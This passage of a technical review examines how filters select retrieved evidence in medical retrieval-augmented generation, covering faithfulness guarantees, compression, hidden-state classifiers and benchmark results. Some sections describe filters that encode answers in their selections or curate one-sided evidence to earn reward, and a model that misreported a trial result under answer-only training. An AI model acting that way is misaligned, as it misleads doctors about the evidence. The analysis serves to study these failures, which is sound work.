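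Sohn and colleagues also describe a 62-year-old man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) who was still short of breath after initial treatment. Without retrieved passages, the generator chose intubation. The top retrieved passage was about tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung under pressure, and with it the generator chose needle decompression, the treatment for that condition. The filter removed this passage and kept others, including one on breathing support for COPD, and the generator then correctly chose BiPAP, which is breathing support through a mask. A doctor reading this log would find the filter's decisions sensible, although the filter was trained to predict a passage's usefulness to the model rather than its clinical relevance.

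Passages are labeled and filtered one at a time, so the filter could discard a passage that is useful only in combination with another. For example, a passage on how to calculate eGFR from creatinine might be useless alone but essential alongside the rule about values below 45. Sohn and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Selecting by what the answer needs

Comparing all the candidates together avoids this problem. MedRGAG, a system by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Retrieval to Generation*, has a selection step called Knowledge-Aware Document Selection (KADS). In a single prompt, it asks GPT-4o-mini to do the following:

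1. Identify the key knowledge points that the question requires.
2. Match each passage to these points, and put irrelevant ones in a group labelled "No Useful Information".
3. Select up to five passages that cover the points without redundancy.

For the metformin question, the points might be which measure of kidney function applies, what to do at an eGFR of 38 in someone already taking the drug, and when to stop it. A log of which passages matched each point would be much more informative than a score. If no passage matched the last point, the doctor would see the gap in the evidence, which a list of high scores could hide.

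The matching is still text written by a language model. It gives a reason that the doctor can assess, but it doesn't prove that the model selected the passages for that reason. The prompt also sets no numeric threshold that could be adjusted if the selection proves too strict.

MedRGAG retrieves only five of its ten candidate documents. Another language model writes the other five as background to fill gaps in the retrieved ones, and KADS selects from all ten. In one example, about a young man with an NF2 mutation, two of the three selected documents were generated, and the system correctly answered that he is at increased risk of meningioma. But if a log listed these documents as evidence without marking which were generated, a doctor could mistake text written from a model's parametric memory for a textbook passage.

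Most of the improvement also came from the generated documents. With Qwen2.5-7B writing the answers, the full system scored 75.6% on MedQA. Without the generated documents it scored 63.5%, barely above the 62.4% that the model reached with no documents at all. Replacing KADS with a simple ranking of the ten candidates lowered the score by only 1.6 points. These results give little indication of how well KADS would filter retrieved passages alone, which is the version that would suit a hospital wanting traceable evidence.

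### Reading the generator's hidden states

A filter can also use the generator's internal state. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a question and a passage, and took the final layer's vector at the last input token. They collected these vectors for 100 helpful and 100 unhelpful passages and trained a small classifier to separate the two groups. One version reduced each vector to two numbers and drew a boundary between the groups. The other trained a small network to move vectors from the same group closer together.

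The classifiers correctly classified 79% to 85% of passages as helpful or unhelpful. Prompting the model for a yes-or-no answer, or using the probabilities of its answers, achieved only 50% to 68% accuracy. The model's internal state therefore contained information about helpfulness that its answers did not reflect.

With this method, "keep" means that the generator's internal state resembled its state on the helpful training examples. The log could record the distance to the boundary, but that distance doesn't correspond to any fact in the passage. Like the monitors, the method reads internal states, so it can't be used directly on a closed model.

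Zeng and colleagues' filter also discards passages that contradict what the model learned in training, if the model seems able to answer the question without retrieval. This added check is riskier in medicine. Its classifier was 91% to 95% accurate and protected the system well against planted misinformation. On general questions with misleading passages in the collection, filtering raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 29.0% to 72.5%. But the model had scored 97.2% on the same questions without retrieval, because the researchers had chosen questions that it could already answer.

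The model's memory was therefore right by design whenever it conflicted with a planted passage. In medicine, a passage may conflict with the model's memory because the guidance has changed. A model that had learned the old creatinine limit could treat the 2016 metformin rule as contradicting what it knows, and the filter would then discard the passage the doctor most needs. Zeng and colleagues note that a model's own signals may not be enough to judge whether a passage is correct when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The problem seems at least as hard when the model is confident but its knowledge is outdated.

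In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the whole set of passages. They trained a classifier to tell whether five documents together were sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or in conflict. They replaced real names and facts with invented ones so the models could not rely on memory. Across 16 models, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%. Hidden states in the middle layers usually worked best, and were generally more informative than attention weights.

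Prompting did little better than chance for most of these models, but it matched the classifier at 82% on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the test. The advantage of using hidden states may therefore shrink as models get better at assessing evidence in writing.

Such a classifier could complement a passage filter. If the filter kept both the old creatinine limit and the current advice, the classifier might flag the conflict before the generator wrote anything. It would not identify which passage was out of date. The conflicts in this test were also simpler, because each was made by copying a document and changing the answer.

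### Keeping the original text or rewriting it

All these filters pass on each candidate's text, or whole segments of it, unchanged. Other systems shorten the retrieved material by rewriting it. *K-COMP* (Cho and Lee, 2025) uses a small language model to define the medical terms in the question and then summarize the retrieved passages. The generator receives the definitions and the summary instead of the passages. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025) also uses a model to rewrite passages, in this case from medical Wikipedia, to remove repetition, but does so to produce training data for other models.

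Rewriting can make a prompt shorter and easier for the generator to use. K-COMP improved most of the automatic scores for answer quality that Cho and Lee measured. But the rewriting model selects and rephrases the evidence, and can add claims that were in none of the passages. For the metformin question, it might write that patients should stop "if eGFR is below 30 or creatinine is above 1.4". This would merge the current rule with the one it replaced, and a reader could not tell from a citation to the summary that the two rules came from different labels.

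Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much traceability such methods lose. The same generator wrote cited answers from differently compressed material, and an automatic evaluator judged whether each citation supported its statement. Mody did this once against the compressed text that the generator had seen, and once against the original sources. For summaries, which did not record their sources, a program first searched the originals for sentences that supported them. These are the results for 944 general-knowledge questions:

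| What the generator received | Share of the original text | Citation precision against the text it saw | Citation precision against the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected original sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A written summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Text with individual words deleted | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Citations to the summaries looked far better than any others when checked against the summaries themselves, but the share of unsupported claims rose from 17% to 88% when Mody checked them against the original sources. Mody calls this "attribution laundering", where agreement with the compressor's text is mistaken for support from the original source. Some of the loss could have come from the summaries being much shorter, but selected sentences still reached 0.42 when they made up only 6% of the original text.

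The last row shows that keeping the original words isn't enough to trace evidence to its source. This method only deleted words, but its implementation didn't record which source each remaining piece came from. A filter needs to pass on a passage's identifier along with its text.

The exact figures are uncertain because the same automatic evaluator searched for the sources and scored the citations, and nobody calibrated it against human judgements. A failed search also does not prove that the source lacks support. Even with the full text, the evaluator accepted only about half of the citations, so the right comparison for 0.12 is 0.51, not a perfect score. A different evaluator found a similar gap on a sample of 100 of these questions, with 0.78 against 0.13. Neither of Mody's datasets was medical.

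The share of expected answers that appeared in the output fell as the selection became shorter, from 0.34 with the full text to 0.15 with the shortest selection. A medical system designed for traceability may therefore need longer prompts.

Not every evidence filter preserves readable text. *ReFilter* (2026) filters evidence token by token and merges it inside the model's vector space. This may handle noisy retrieval well, but a doctor cannot read the filtered vectors.

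### Readable decisions from an unreadable filter

The second premise in the case for filtering was that people can read a filter's decisions. A doctor who knows the 2016 label can spot a wrongly kept creatinine limit without understanding how the filter works. This is possible because the log refers to a specific text, and whether that text answers the question doesn't depend on any model.

The score of 0.70 next to that passage doesn't explain why the filter kept it. The score may have come from a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, or from a closed model that the hospital can't examine. Saxena and colleagues object to opaque rankings, and their objection applies equally to a neural filter that gives only a number. The doctor can't tell from one mistake whether the filter tends to keep outdated labels or only misjudged this one. Finding out requires testing the filter on many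 annotated examples, which gives an error rate but doesn't explain any individual decision.

How a reader should interpret a filter's decisions also depends on what it was trained to predict. If a filter trained on relevance discards the instruction to stop below 30, it has made an error. A filter trained on the generator's confidence might discard the same passage, as intended, because the generator can already produce the rule without it. The two log entries could be identical. They would show which passage the filter discarded but only partly explain why, so the log should also state what the filter was trained to predict.

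## What removing passages before generation guarantees

A filter can exclude a passage completely, which attention can't do, even if the filter itself is opaque. If it discards the passage with the old creatinine limit, the generator never receives that passage, whatever led to the decision and even if it was wrong.

### The guarantee in symbols

Let *q* be the question and *D* the set of retrieved passages. The filter *f* keeps a subset *S*, and the generator *g* writes the answer *y*:

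$$S = f(q, D), \qquad y = g(q, S)$$

*D* is missing from the second equation, so the retrieved passages can affect the answer only through *S*. If a different set of passages leads the filter to keep the same *S*, the generator receives the same prompt and gives the same answer. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, in which case the probabilities stay the same:

$$P(y \mid q, S, D) = P(y \mid q, S)$$

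If someone replaced the passage on contrast imaging with a page from a cookbook, and the filter still kept the same two passages, every possible answer would be exactly as likely as before. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

The guarantee holds only if the equations describe the actual system. It fails if the prompt also lists the titles of discarded passages, if those passages appeared earlier in the same conversation, or if the generator can run its own searches.

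A discarded passage can also have an indirect effect by changing which other passages the filter keeps. This can happen when a filter compares all the passages in one prompt, as KADS does. Such a filter might discard two contradictory passages, although it would have kept either one alone. Scoring each passage separately against a fixed threshold prevents this, because deleting a discarded passage then leaves *S* unchanged.

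The equations do not guarantee that the answer rests on the passages the filter keeps. A generator that ignores *S* and answers every question from memory still satisfies *y = g(q, S)*, because a function can be constant in one of its arguments. The generator's parameters are part of *g*, so anything the model learned in training remains available to it. The equations therefore guarantee only that the discarded passages themselves cannot affect the answer. The information in those passages still can, if the model also learned it in training.

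### Select-then-predict classifiers

The design predates RAG. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted text classifiers to justify their predictions, and named medicine as a field that needs this. They split the classifier in two. A selector picks a few words from a beer review, and a predictor sees only those words and predicts the reviewer's ratings. They trained both parts together to minimise this cost:

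$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted rating, *y* is the true one, and *z<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the selector picks word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong ratings, the second long selections and the third scattered ones. The training data didn't mark which words mattered. When the selector picked 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of them came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance. For an attention-based model that picked 13% of the words, the figure was 80.6%.

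Jain and Wallace, who had argued that attention is not explanation, later worked with their critics Wiegreffe and Pinter on a simpler version. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced FRESH, which trains the parts one after another:

1. A first model reads the full texts and learns to predict the labels. Its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score.
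2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous stretch.
3. A new classifier learns to predict the labels from these extracts alone.

The guarantee concerns only the final classifier, so the importance scores don't have to explain the first model correctly. The final classifier receives only the extract, which Jain and colleagues therefore call a faithful explanation "by construction". One of their tasks was to infer from a clinical trial's abstract how a treatment compared with an alternative on a given outcome. With 10% of the text, the best version of FRESH reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a model given the full text and 0.53 for the jointly trained design of Lei and colleagues. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular extract or how the classifier uses it.

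The term "faithful" is more accurate for beer-review classification than for medical question answering. A classifier can't learn from its training data what a particular customer thought of a particular beer, so without the extract it could only guess. A medical generator can often answer from its training alone. Li and colleagues' generator, for example, answered most MedQA questions correctly without any documents. Filtering the text first therefore gives much weaker assurance in medical RAG that the selected text produced the answer.

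### How a selection can carry the answer

Even for classifiers, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the selected words explain the prediction. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that first reads the whole review and classifies it as positive or negative. It then passes on the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can recover the label by counting the words, so its prediction depends entirely on the extract, as the guarantee requires, but not on which words the extract contains.

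A medical filter could do the same with whole passages. Suppose that it works out from all five metformin passages whether the patient should stop, and that the generator has learned this code:

| Filter's own conclusion | What it keeps | What the generator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | One passage | "Stop metformin" |
| Continue | Two passages | "Reassess, and stop below 30" |

The log would record every decision accurately, but a reader would mistakenly look for the reason in the content of the passages rather than in how many passages there were.

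This example would be easy to spot. In a subtler version by Zheng and colleagues, the selector passes on the three most positive words if it has classified the review as positive, and the three most negative if it has classified it as negative. The extract looks like an excellent reason for the prediction, but the classification happened inside the selector, where nobody can see it.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as possible labels, then the best solution under a length penalty never selects more than one feature, because the choice of feature is enough to convey the label. A four-option exam question with five retrieved passages has the same structure, since keeping only the first passage could mean A, keeping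 only the second could mean B, and so on.

In practice, selectors trained jointly with a predictor have encoded the answer in their choice of inputs. On images of handwritten digits, one such system reached 96.0% accuracy with a predictor that saw a single pixel. To check whether the pixel itself was informative, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent predictor on random subsets of pixels, so that it couldn't learn the selector's code. Given the same single pixels, it was 11.4% accurate, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, the same method's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with an independent one, close to chance.

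The remedy is to train the predictor in this independent way from the start. On the digits, that system scored 93.8%, and 86.7% under the independent check. Two radiologists compared what four methods selected from 50 X-rays, judging whether each selection showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They gave the independently trained system an average rank of 1.08, and the next best 2.29.

Separate training weakens such codes but doesn't rule them out. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, their accuracy was 69.1% for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH. On news articles, where chance is 25%, it was 41.4% and 35.4%. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, though Jacovi and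 Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it.

A selection can also be meaningless without any code. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that replacing a small recurrent network with BERT, a pre-trained language model, made the selected words worse. In 12.4% of their test reviews, the BERT version predicted the label correctly from a selection that was at least half punctuation and function words and contained at most a fifth of the words people had marked as relevant. They think this happens because BERT's vectors for different words in a text become too similar to tell apart.

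High accuracy from a short extract is therefore poor evidence that the extract is a good explanation, but researchers still use it that way. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, call select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" and use the predictor's accuracy to measure the quality of the extracts, although the single pixels would also score very highly on that measure.

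### What this means for a medical filter

A filter's choice of passages can work as a code only if the generator has been trained to decode it. This is unlikely when a hospital adds a filter to an off-the-shelf generator, because nobody trained that generator to treat "one passage" as meaning "stop". Training the filter and the generator together increases the risk.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe another failure that needs no code, which they call the dominant selector. The selector reaches its decision from one part of the text, then passes on a different part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. This could work with any generator that responds to ordinary text. Suppose that training rewards a filter whenever the generator's answer matches the exam key. A capable filter could earn the reward by working out an answer *a* itself and keeping the passages most likely to make the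 generator write it:

$$S = \arg\max_{S' \subseteq D} P_g(a \mid q, S')$$

If *a* is correct, this strategy earns as much as an impartial selection would. If *a* is wrong, it produces one-sided evidence for a wrong answer. A filter that had learned the pre-2016 rule might keep the old creatinine limit and the advice against starting metformin, but discard the advice on continuing it below 45. The generator would then write that the patient must stop metformin and cite two genuine labelling passages. The doctor might take their agreement as confirmation, and would need a log that includes the discarded text to see that the filter had created this agreement by removing the passage that disagreed.

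The experiments on encoding used classifiers, so they can't show how often medical filters behave this way. The filter in RAG² has some incentive to do so, because its training labels depend partly on whether a passage leads the generator to the correct answer. But it is a small model that sees one passage at a time, which limits its ability to work out an answer and select passages that favour it. HyKGE ranks facts partly by how well they match a drafted answer, so the draft openly influences which facts are selected. Training on experts' relevance judgements, as Kim and colleagues did, removes the reward for confirming an answer.

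### When one model both retrieves and answers

The incentive is stronger when there is no separate filter. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its own search queries, read the results and search again if necessary. It can search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts. It then summarizes the evidence with numbered citations and gives an answer. The model controls both which evidence it retrieves and how its answer uses that evidence, which Chen and colleagues call the "dual-control problem".

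They first fine-tuned the model on 38,000 worked examples, selected for correct answers and claims that the retrieved text supported. They then continued with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt questions and reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. One version earned its reward for correct answers alone. The other used this formula:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{support}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{support}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{relevant}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{concise}}$$

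A separate model estimates how strongly the cited text supports each claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, *r*<sub>support</sub> is the average score. Otherwise, *r*<sub>support</sub> is −0.5, and the term in square brackets cancels the reward for a correct answer. Chen and colleagues call this a faithfulness gate, although it checks support. The last two terms reward searches that return relevant text and penalise using many searches.

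| Training | Accuracy | Claims uncited or unsupported | Accuracy with irrelevant evidence | Accuracy with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Then rewarded with the gate | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the share of uncited or unsupported claims. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its share rose from 15.2% to 30.5%, then fell to 4.3% with the gate. When the 7-billion-parameter model's reward still included support but not the gate, the share was 12.8%. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and physicians agreed with it on 91.3% of a sample of 300.

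A system can give the correct answer and still misreport the evidence, as happened with a 62-year-old man who had newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had survived a heart attack two years earlier. Both versions recommended metformin with empagliflozin, which matched the answer key. The version without the gate, which had retrieved only one guideline, added that drugs like empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The gated version retrieved the trial report and described the result correctly. A doctor who relied on the ungated version's summary would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

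The last two columns of the table come closer to testing faithfulness, because Chen and colleagues replaced the evidence with search results from unrelated questions. The model rewarded only for correct answers then lost about 5 points, while the gated model lost nearly 17. Gated training apparently made the answers depend more on the retrieved text. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, because they describe a test on 800 questions but report normal scores identical to the averages over the full benchmarks, which contain several thousand.

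The gated model still answered more than half of the questions correctly with no evidence, so it could draw heavily on memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces support but can't establish whether the evidence influenced the decision. The greater dependence on evidence also has a drawback, since the gated model did worst of the three when the evidence was irrelevant. A hospital might accept that if the system told the doctor it had found no useful evidence, but this test measured only accuracy.

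### Building answers from extracts

The gate discourages answers from memory during training, but it doesn't prevent them when a doctor uses the system. A stricter design restricts what the answer can contain. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built one for a shared task in which research teams answered questions about patients from their hospital notes. Their system marks the relevant sentences in the notes. A language model then writes a template for the answer, such as an introductory line and a list, and the software copies the marked sentences into it word for word, with their sentence numbers.

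The copied part of such an answer matches the source by design. If someone changed the 30 in the metformin passage to 25, the system would print 25, as long as it still selected the passage. The model's memory can affect the answer only through the choice of sentences and the template. Kovács and colleagues warn that the template can introduce errors because a language model writes it.

The main drawback is that the answers are less fluent. When asked why a patient had needed emergency surgery, the system returned a list of three sentences from his notes. Two described his ruptured aneurysm and the operation, but the third described how his wound was healing, which didn't answer the question. The task also limited answers to 75 words, so the system often had a language model shorten the result, which meant the model could again add information from memory. Here, the model shortened the sentence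 on the operation and reduced the one on the wound to "See also" and a number. The published scores therefore don't measure a purely verbatim system.

Coverage suffers too. The system found 56.8% of the sentences that annotators considered essential, and only 48.1% of the sentences it cited were essential. The organisers' baseline, a much larger model, was more precise at 71.6% but found only 21.9% of the essential sentences. A better selector could improve the system's figures, but extracts still couldn't state a conclusion that no source states. The metformin label gives rules for ranges of eGFR, but nothing in it says that this particular woman need not automatically stop taking the drug. The template would have to say so, or the doctor would have to work it out.

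### Certifying one claim at a time

Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, restricts an answer's claims instead of its wording. The system has templates for eight types of question, including dosage, interactions and monitoring. It turns each question into a few candidate claims, then uses word overlap and a list of telltale phrases to score every claim against every passage for support, conflict and limiting conditions. For each signal, it uses the claim's highest score from any passage. Based on these scores and the question type, it certifies the claim, adds a condition, flags a conflict or omits the claim. Each claim it expresses comes with a certificate that records the claim's status, evidence and scores. Finally, the system answers in full, answers in part, reports a conflict or abstains.

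A fixed template produces the claims, so a fact from memory can't appear between them. On 319 test questions, the system made no unsupported critical claims, kept 99.7% of the usable ones and chose the right type of response 90.0% of the time.

These figures depend on weak labels, which Shao derived automatically from how the dataset was built. Human reviewers checked 100 items against official sources and agreed with the labels on 73. Most disagreements were about whether the evidence supported a claim fully or only under certain conditions, an important distinction in prescribing.

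Shao also tested whether shortcuts could explain the results. A rule that ignored the evidence and always chose the most common response for the question type was right 89.3% of the time. Taking the source type into account as well raised this to 93.1%, above the full system's 90.0%. The system's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it used the evidence, although, as Shao points out, such rules can't select claims or produce certificates.

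The certificates have a similar problem. Shao shuffled the evidence between 78 test questions whose sources and evidence were absent from the training data. The system's rate of choosing the right response fell from 76.9% to 62.8%, but it still retained 97.1% of the usable claims. The measured rate of unsupported critical claims stayed at zero even though claims were paired with the wrong evidence, so that rate can't show that the certificates are sound.

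Certification reduced coverage only slightly in testing, where the system still expressed 95.9% of the critical claims. In practice, the system would be unable to answer any question that doesn't fit one of the eight types, and its answers would be limited to what the templates can express. It could also flag a conflict for the wrong reason. In the metformin case, the old creatinine limit could trigger a warning by itself, because one strongly worded passage is enough and the scores don't measure whether a label is still in force.

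## What filtering does to the quality of medical answers

A filtered-out passage never reaches the generator, but removing it improves the answer only if it would have made the answer worse and enough useful text remains. Kim and colleagues, a team led from Yale, have run the most thorough test of this in medicine. They had medical experts trace where conventional RAG loses evidence, then added a filter and a better search step and tested the result on new questions. Their revised version of 4 December 2026 replaces the figures in their 2025 preprint.

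### Where conventional RAG loses the evidence

Kim and colleagues used 200 questions. Half were questions patients had asked doctors on an online platform, and the rest came from preparation material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieved passages, which gave 800 responses. The retriever searched millions of PubMed articles and Wikipedia passages, along with textbooks and clinical guidelines, and the generator received the top 16 passages unfiltered.

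Eighteen medical experts, half of them medical students, produced 80,482 annotations, using the must-have statements for each question as the standard. For the patients' questions, clinicians had already marked these statements in the doctors' answers. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations. As a check, a medical student labelled 293 statements and agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of them.

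The experts followed the evidence through three stages:

- Retrieval: the students compared each passage with each must-have statement.
- Selection: the students matched the references in each response to the retrieved passages, to see which ones the model had cited.
- Generation: residents and clinical fellows judged whether each statement in a response was factual and whether the response covered the must-have statements, without knowing which model wrote it or whether it had received passages.

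Most of the loss happened at retrieval. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among their 16. On average, the passages for a question covered 40.7% of its must-have statements.

The models then cited poorly from the passages they received. Only 41.3% and 43.0% of the two models' cited passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 27.4%. The cited passages covered 30.6% of the must-have statements for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama. These figures describe the evidence a reader would see, which is only a rough guide to what the model selected internally.

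Conventional RAG lowered the share of responses with no factual error by up to 6.0 percentage points and coverage of the must-have statements by up to 5.3 points. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often factual. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited gave people 400 mg to see how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its response.

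These associations don't prove that bad passages caused the errors, since a hard question could lead to both a poor citation and a wrong statement. The evidence on omissions is somewhat stronger. Models more often left out a must-have statement when its evidence was missing or uncited, and sometimes the same model had included that statement when it answered without passages.

### What the filter adds

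Kim and colleagues trained a filter on the students' relevance labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs. The filter is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reads one pair at a time and answers yes or no. It checks the top 256 passages, and the generator receives the highest-ranked passages the filter keeps, up to 32 in the main tests. If the filter keeps none, the generator answers without passages.

On questions held out from its training, the filter reached an F1 of 0.623. For comparison, a filter that kept everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.218, the share of relevant passages in the labelled set:

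$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.218 \times 1}{0.218 + 1} \approx 0.36$$

GPT-4o, prompted for the same task without training, reached 0.442, and the untrained Llama reached 0.521. The expert labels clearly helped, but the trained filter still makes many mistakes. If its precision and recall were equal, it would discard more than a third of the relevant passages, and more than a third of those it kept would be irrelevant. The task is also harder for the filter than it was for the students, because the filter gets only the question and the passage, while the students could compare each passage with the must-have statements.

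The other change was query reformulation, which RAG² also uses. The model first answers the question without retrieval, and the retriever then searches with this draft answer instead of the question. Most of Kim and colleagues' results are for filtering and reformulation combined, which they call "enhanced RAG", so gains from the better search could easily be credited to the filter. One analysis separates the two, using 2,374 questions from five medical multiple-choice benchmarks. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data. If the range includes 0, the change could be due to chance.

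| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Change from no passages | Llama-3.1-70B | Change from no passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 53.9% | | 66.0% | |
| Conventional RAG | 56.0% | +2.1 (0.0 to 4.1) | 66.7% | +0.7 (−1.0 to 2.3) |
| Filter only | 57.8% | +3.9 (1.9 to 6.0) | 67.0% | +1.0 (−0.6 to 2.7) |
| Reformulation only | 58.7% | +4.8 (2.8 to 6.9) | 68.4% | +2.4 (0.8 to 4.0) |
| Both | 60.5% | +6.6 (4.6 to 8.6) | 68.6% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.2) |

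Unfiltered passages raised the 8B model's score 2.1 points above its unaided score. Filtering them, without reformulation, added about 1.8 more, for a total gain of 3.9. The filter also added 1.8 points when combined with reformulation. For the 70B model, the filter added 0.3 points to conventional RAG and 0.2 to reformulation, gains that are indistinguishable from zero. Reformulation improved both models' scores more than filtering did.

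Results varied a lot across the five benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On MedQA, unfiltered passages lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.6%, and filtering raised it to 70.2%. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 62.0% with no passages, 64.2% with unfiltered passages and 60.2% with filtered ones. The filter may have discarded useful passages on MMLU-Pro, but with only 374 questions, the differences could also be due to chance.

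### Published cases and hospital records

The JAMA Clinical Challenges are case reports from the journals of the American Medical Association. Each one describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, with four options. Kim and colleagues gave the models the text of 1,278 cases from eight specialties, without the images:

| Model | Accuracy without passages | Change with conventional RAG | Change with filter and reformulation |
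|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | −0.3 (−4.1 to 3.6) | +5.0 (2.0 to 7.9) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.5) | +3.5 (0.8 to 6.3) |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | −2.2 (−5.1 to 0.7) | +2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) |

Conventional RAG had no measurable effect on these three models, while the enhanced version helped all of them. The component analysis covered only the benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of this improvement came from the filter.

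The third test used 2,019 dermatology consultations from two hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The records are not public, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. The models read the notes up to the doctor's assessment, then ranked possible diagnoses. Another language model checked whether these matched the documented ones.

For the 8B model, the top-ranked diagnosis was correct 10.5 points more often with enhanced RAG than with no passages (P < 0.001). Conventional RAG accounted for 8.2 of those points, so the filter and reformulation together added little. The 70B model barely changed with conventional RAG but gained 5.3 points (3.2 to 7.3) with enhanced RAG. The share of documented diagnoses in its top five rose by only 1.0 point (−0.1 to 2.1).

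Two dermatology residents also rated the 8B model's lists for 40 of these patients, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged at least one of the top three diagnoses appropriate in 85.0% of cases with enhanced RAG and 75.0% with conventional RAG. The 10-point difference has an interval from −2.5 to 25.0, so it is suggestive at best. With every method, including no retrieval, the lists missed a documented severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

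Kim and colleagues then repeated the expert annotation on a small set of JAMA cases with the 8B model. In 27 cases, filtering raised the share of relevant passages among the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7%, so almost half of the passages that passed the filter were still irrelevant. Of the passages the model cited, 36.3% were irrelevant, down from 51.0%. In 45 cases, 91.1% of the model's statements were factual with filtering, compared with 87.4% for conventional RAG, a difference that could be due to chance (−1.0 to 8.5 percentage points).

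The number of cases with no relevant passage in the top eight was five with conventional RAG and six with the enhanced version. Reformulation can make retrieval worse, as it did for a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. The model's first draft favoured parvovirus B19, so the retriever searched for that and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis. A filter can only select from the passages the retriever finds, so a log of its decisions in such a case could look sensible even though the passages were about the wrong disease.

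### Why stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues ran nine models on the five benchmarks. Enhanced RAG beat conventional RAG for all nine, but its advantage over answering without passages generally shrank as the models got better. The advantage was 6.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for GPT-4o. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, scored 1.0 point lower with enhanced RAG than without passages. The interval for GPT-5.4 runs from −2.3 to 0.3, so the loss may not be real, but there is no sign of a gain.

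Conventional RAG harmed GPT-5.4 more than it harmed the weaker models, cutting its accuracy on the JAMA cases from 85.4% to 80.4%. Enhanced RAG raised accuracy to 84.4%. That improvement over conventional RAG was about as large as for the weaker models, but GPT-5.4 still scored highest on these cases without retrieval.

One likely explanation is that a strong model already knows most of what the collection contains, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead it. If so, the result may not carry over to the questions hospitals most need retrieval for, such as those about a new guideline, a local protocol or a patient's own record. A model can't have learned these in training, and benchmarks rarely test them.

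The enhanced system was less accurate on the JAMA cases when it searched only textbooks, clinical guidelines and a medical reference work. A hospital that limits its system to authoritative sources might therefore get less accurate answers.

Li and Ouyang (2024), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, asked when a selector helps, and suspected that researchers mostly publish selectors that do. They simulated selection instead of building a filter. For each question, HotpotQA provides a pool of sentences, with labels for the "gold" ones that the answer needs. Li and Ouyang included each gold sentence with one probability and each distractor with another, which let them imitate retrievers and filters of any quality in hundreds of experiments. The scores below are F1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

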